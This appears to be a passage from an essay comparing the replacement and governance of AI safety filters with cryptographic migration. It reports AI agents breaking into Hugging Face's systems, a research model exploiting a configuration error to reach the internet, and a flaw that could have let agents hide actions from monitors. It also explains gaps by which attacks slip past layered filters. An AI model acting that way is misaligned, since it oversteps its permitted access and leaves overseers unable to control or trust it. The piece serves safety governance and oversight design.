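Developers also need to agree on which weaknesses are urgent. Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back* reported that Anthropic had drafted a scale for the severity of jailbreaks and wanted to develop it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Cryptographers already have a rough equivalent in bits of security strength. Jailbreaks have no such number, because their severity depends on what they unlock and whether other models offer the same help. Anthropic said several less capable models could find the same software flaws that the Amazon researchers had obtained from Fable 5.

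### What an exchange needs

To replace a safeguard without leaving a gap, a developer first needs a written statement of what the safeguard must achieve. Anthropic's lists of harmful and harmless content are part of such a statement, and its researchers can change them and generate new training data when a new danger appears. But a list of topics doesn't define how strong the filter has to be. A fuller statement might require that outside testers with 1,000 hours can't get detailed answers to more than half of a set of weapons questions, and that the filter refuses no more than 0.1% of ordinary requests and 1% of chemistry students' questions. Any filter that meets these conditions could replace any other, roughly as one Aead can replace another in Tink.

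The developer also needs a test set of attacks that were not used to build the new filter and harmless requests that resemble them. Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose work had not gone into the training data. They used the same exchanges to choose the weights for the probe and the larger filter in each combination, which slightly inflated the result, but equal weights worked almost as well. The developer should add each new jailbreak to the set and number each version, as it should with an evaluation.

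The scoring needs checking as well. Sharma and colleagues found that their most successful testers had mainly exploited the grading, either by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by eliciting very long answers that picked up points. One report seemed at first to contain a universal jailbreak, but an installation mistake had let through up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) after the filter raised a flag. The fault was in the system around the filter, which is a common problem with cryptographic software too. Testers therefore need to attack the complete system that people will use.

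Running old and new filters side by side is easier than in cryptography, where both ends of a connection need the new algorithm. A developer can have the new filter classify live traffic while only the old one's decisions take effect. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final design this way on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026.

The requests on which the two filters disagree are more useful than the totals from such a trial. Suppose the old filter refuses 730 of a million requests, the new one refuses 500, and 300 of these are refused by both. The new filter would allow 430 requests that the old one refused, and refuse 200 that the old one allowed. Reviewers can read all 630 to find out whether the new filter lets through anything dangerous and which harmless users it would newly block. If they are unsure, the developer can run both filters for a while and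 refuse any request that either one flags, which would be 930 in a million.

An administrator who has trouble with a new key exchange can return to X25519, which is still secure against today's computers, but a developer that replaced a filter because attackers had beaten it can't safely return to the old one. The developer can instead prepare a reduced service. When Fable 5's filter blocks a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Unlike a TLS downgrade, this fallback leaves the attacker worse off. The protection is limited, however, because Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws.

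Finally, the developer needs a second safeguard that fails for different reasons. Cunningham and colleagues compared the scores that their filters gave to the same attacks. The probe and an external filter agreed less closely than two external filters did, and combining the probe with an external filter worked best. This is probably because the probe reads the model's internal signals and the external filter reads the text, much as ML-KEM and HQC depend on different mathematics. But both learned from the same kind of data, so they may both miss attacks that the data doesn't cover.

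The final design also gives up some of this protection to save computing. The larger filter checks only what the probe sends it, so an attack that keeps the probe's score low gets past both. A hybrid key exchange doesn't have this gap. A developer could narrow the gap in the filters by also sending a random sample of the remaining traffic to the larger one and having a separate team check the records for misuse afterwards.

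### When no replacement is ready

OpenAI stopped work twice in 2026 because its safeguards were not good enough. In July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) of its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI had also stopped its frontier models from doing work in its research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access.

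OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, describes a gradual restart in which the company reviewed one workload at a time. OpenAI first restored a more limited way to run code and moved safety research into the secured systems ahead of other work. The partial ban on Triple DES worked in a similar way.

The second pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and letting them use tools. Training and internal use resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. CNA's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates the incident to 2 September, which would mean more than two weeks passed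 before the pause.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, and some of them reached the internet. The company fixed these problems and barred internet access during the training of its frontier models. It also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out routes that are harder to exploit or that its monitors would detect.

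The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, had found several further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this.

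A pause resembles refusing a broken cipher before its successor is widespread. Browser makers could drop RC4 because websites could switch to another cipher by changing a setting. But OpenAI had no finished replacement, so refusing the old safeguard meant stopping the work until it had built a new one. The closest cryptographic case would be a bank that shuts its online service because every cipher it supports has failed.

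These stoppages also affect different people. OpenAI's pauses delayed its own research, and Help Net Security reports that the stricter standards had brought significant costs and delays. The suspension of Fable 5 cut off every user, including those whose work had nothing to do with hacking. In both cases a single company stopped while its competitors could continue. Without a shared date like the one for RC4, a company under commercial pressure has reason to keep pauses short and accept weaker evidence that a repair works, much as a website owner has reason to keep an old cipher.

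A developer that rushes out a filter may block one attack but enable another, as websites did when they switched to RC4 to avoid the BEAST attack. It is safer to offer a reduced service while testing the replacement, and to shut down completely only if the reduced service is also dangerous. Developers can't do either once a model's weights are public.

### Whether easy change makes safeguards easy to weaken

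A company that can replace a filter in an afternoon can loosen it just as quickly. Most filters give each request a score and refuse those above a threshold, so an engineer can weaken one just by raising the threshold. Carmakers make the key in a car's start-up code permanent for a similar reason.

Commercial pressure pushes companies to loosen safeguards. Anthropic reported that many users had complained that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad. Suppose a company raises its threshold for refusing requests, and refusals fall from 5,000 a day to 2,000 while ten additional dangerous answers get through. The company sees the drop in refusals the same day, but it may never learn of the dangerous answers, because the people who received them have no reason to complain.

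A fixed filter weakens as attackers learn how it works, and Peng and colleagues describe defences that lasted only hours. For a model that runs on the developer's servers, it is therefore safer to control who can change a safeguard and record each change than to make the safeguard permanent. Signed software updates work this way.

One person on call could be allowed to tighten an AI filter's threshold, since the worst result is a day of unnecessary refusals. Loosening it could require a second person whose job doesn't depend on sales, and a new run of the test set. The record would show the old and new versions, the test results, the reason and the names of both people. Loosening the threshold would also prompt a check of the evidence register, because a safety claim that relied on the stricter filter may no longer hold. An emergency exception would expire after a few days unless both people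 renewed it.

These rules have to apply to the AI system as well as the staff. The weakness that could have hidden agents' actions from OpenAI's monitors would have let the agents bypass a safeguard without authorisation. A model therefore shouldn't control the settings of any filter or monitor applied to it, just as the sender of a JSON Web Token shouldn't control how the server checks the token. OpenAI has reduced the number of standing privileges in its research systems, which helps for the same reason.

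OpenAI's monitoring also shows how to make caution the default. Automated investigators examine suspicious activity, and the company aims to issue any alert within 30 minutes. If an alert suggests a serious breach and the teams can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing used by the work it covers, so a company short of computing power will be tempted to cut it back.

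Requiring authorisation and keeping records protects users well against mistakes, intruders and a single careless employee. It protects them much less against a company that decides, through its proper procedure, to accept more risk. Outsiders could object to such a decision only if they could see the record and run the tests themselves. METR and Redwood could not yet confirm OpenAI's repairs even after OpenAI let them review its systems.
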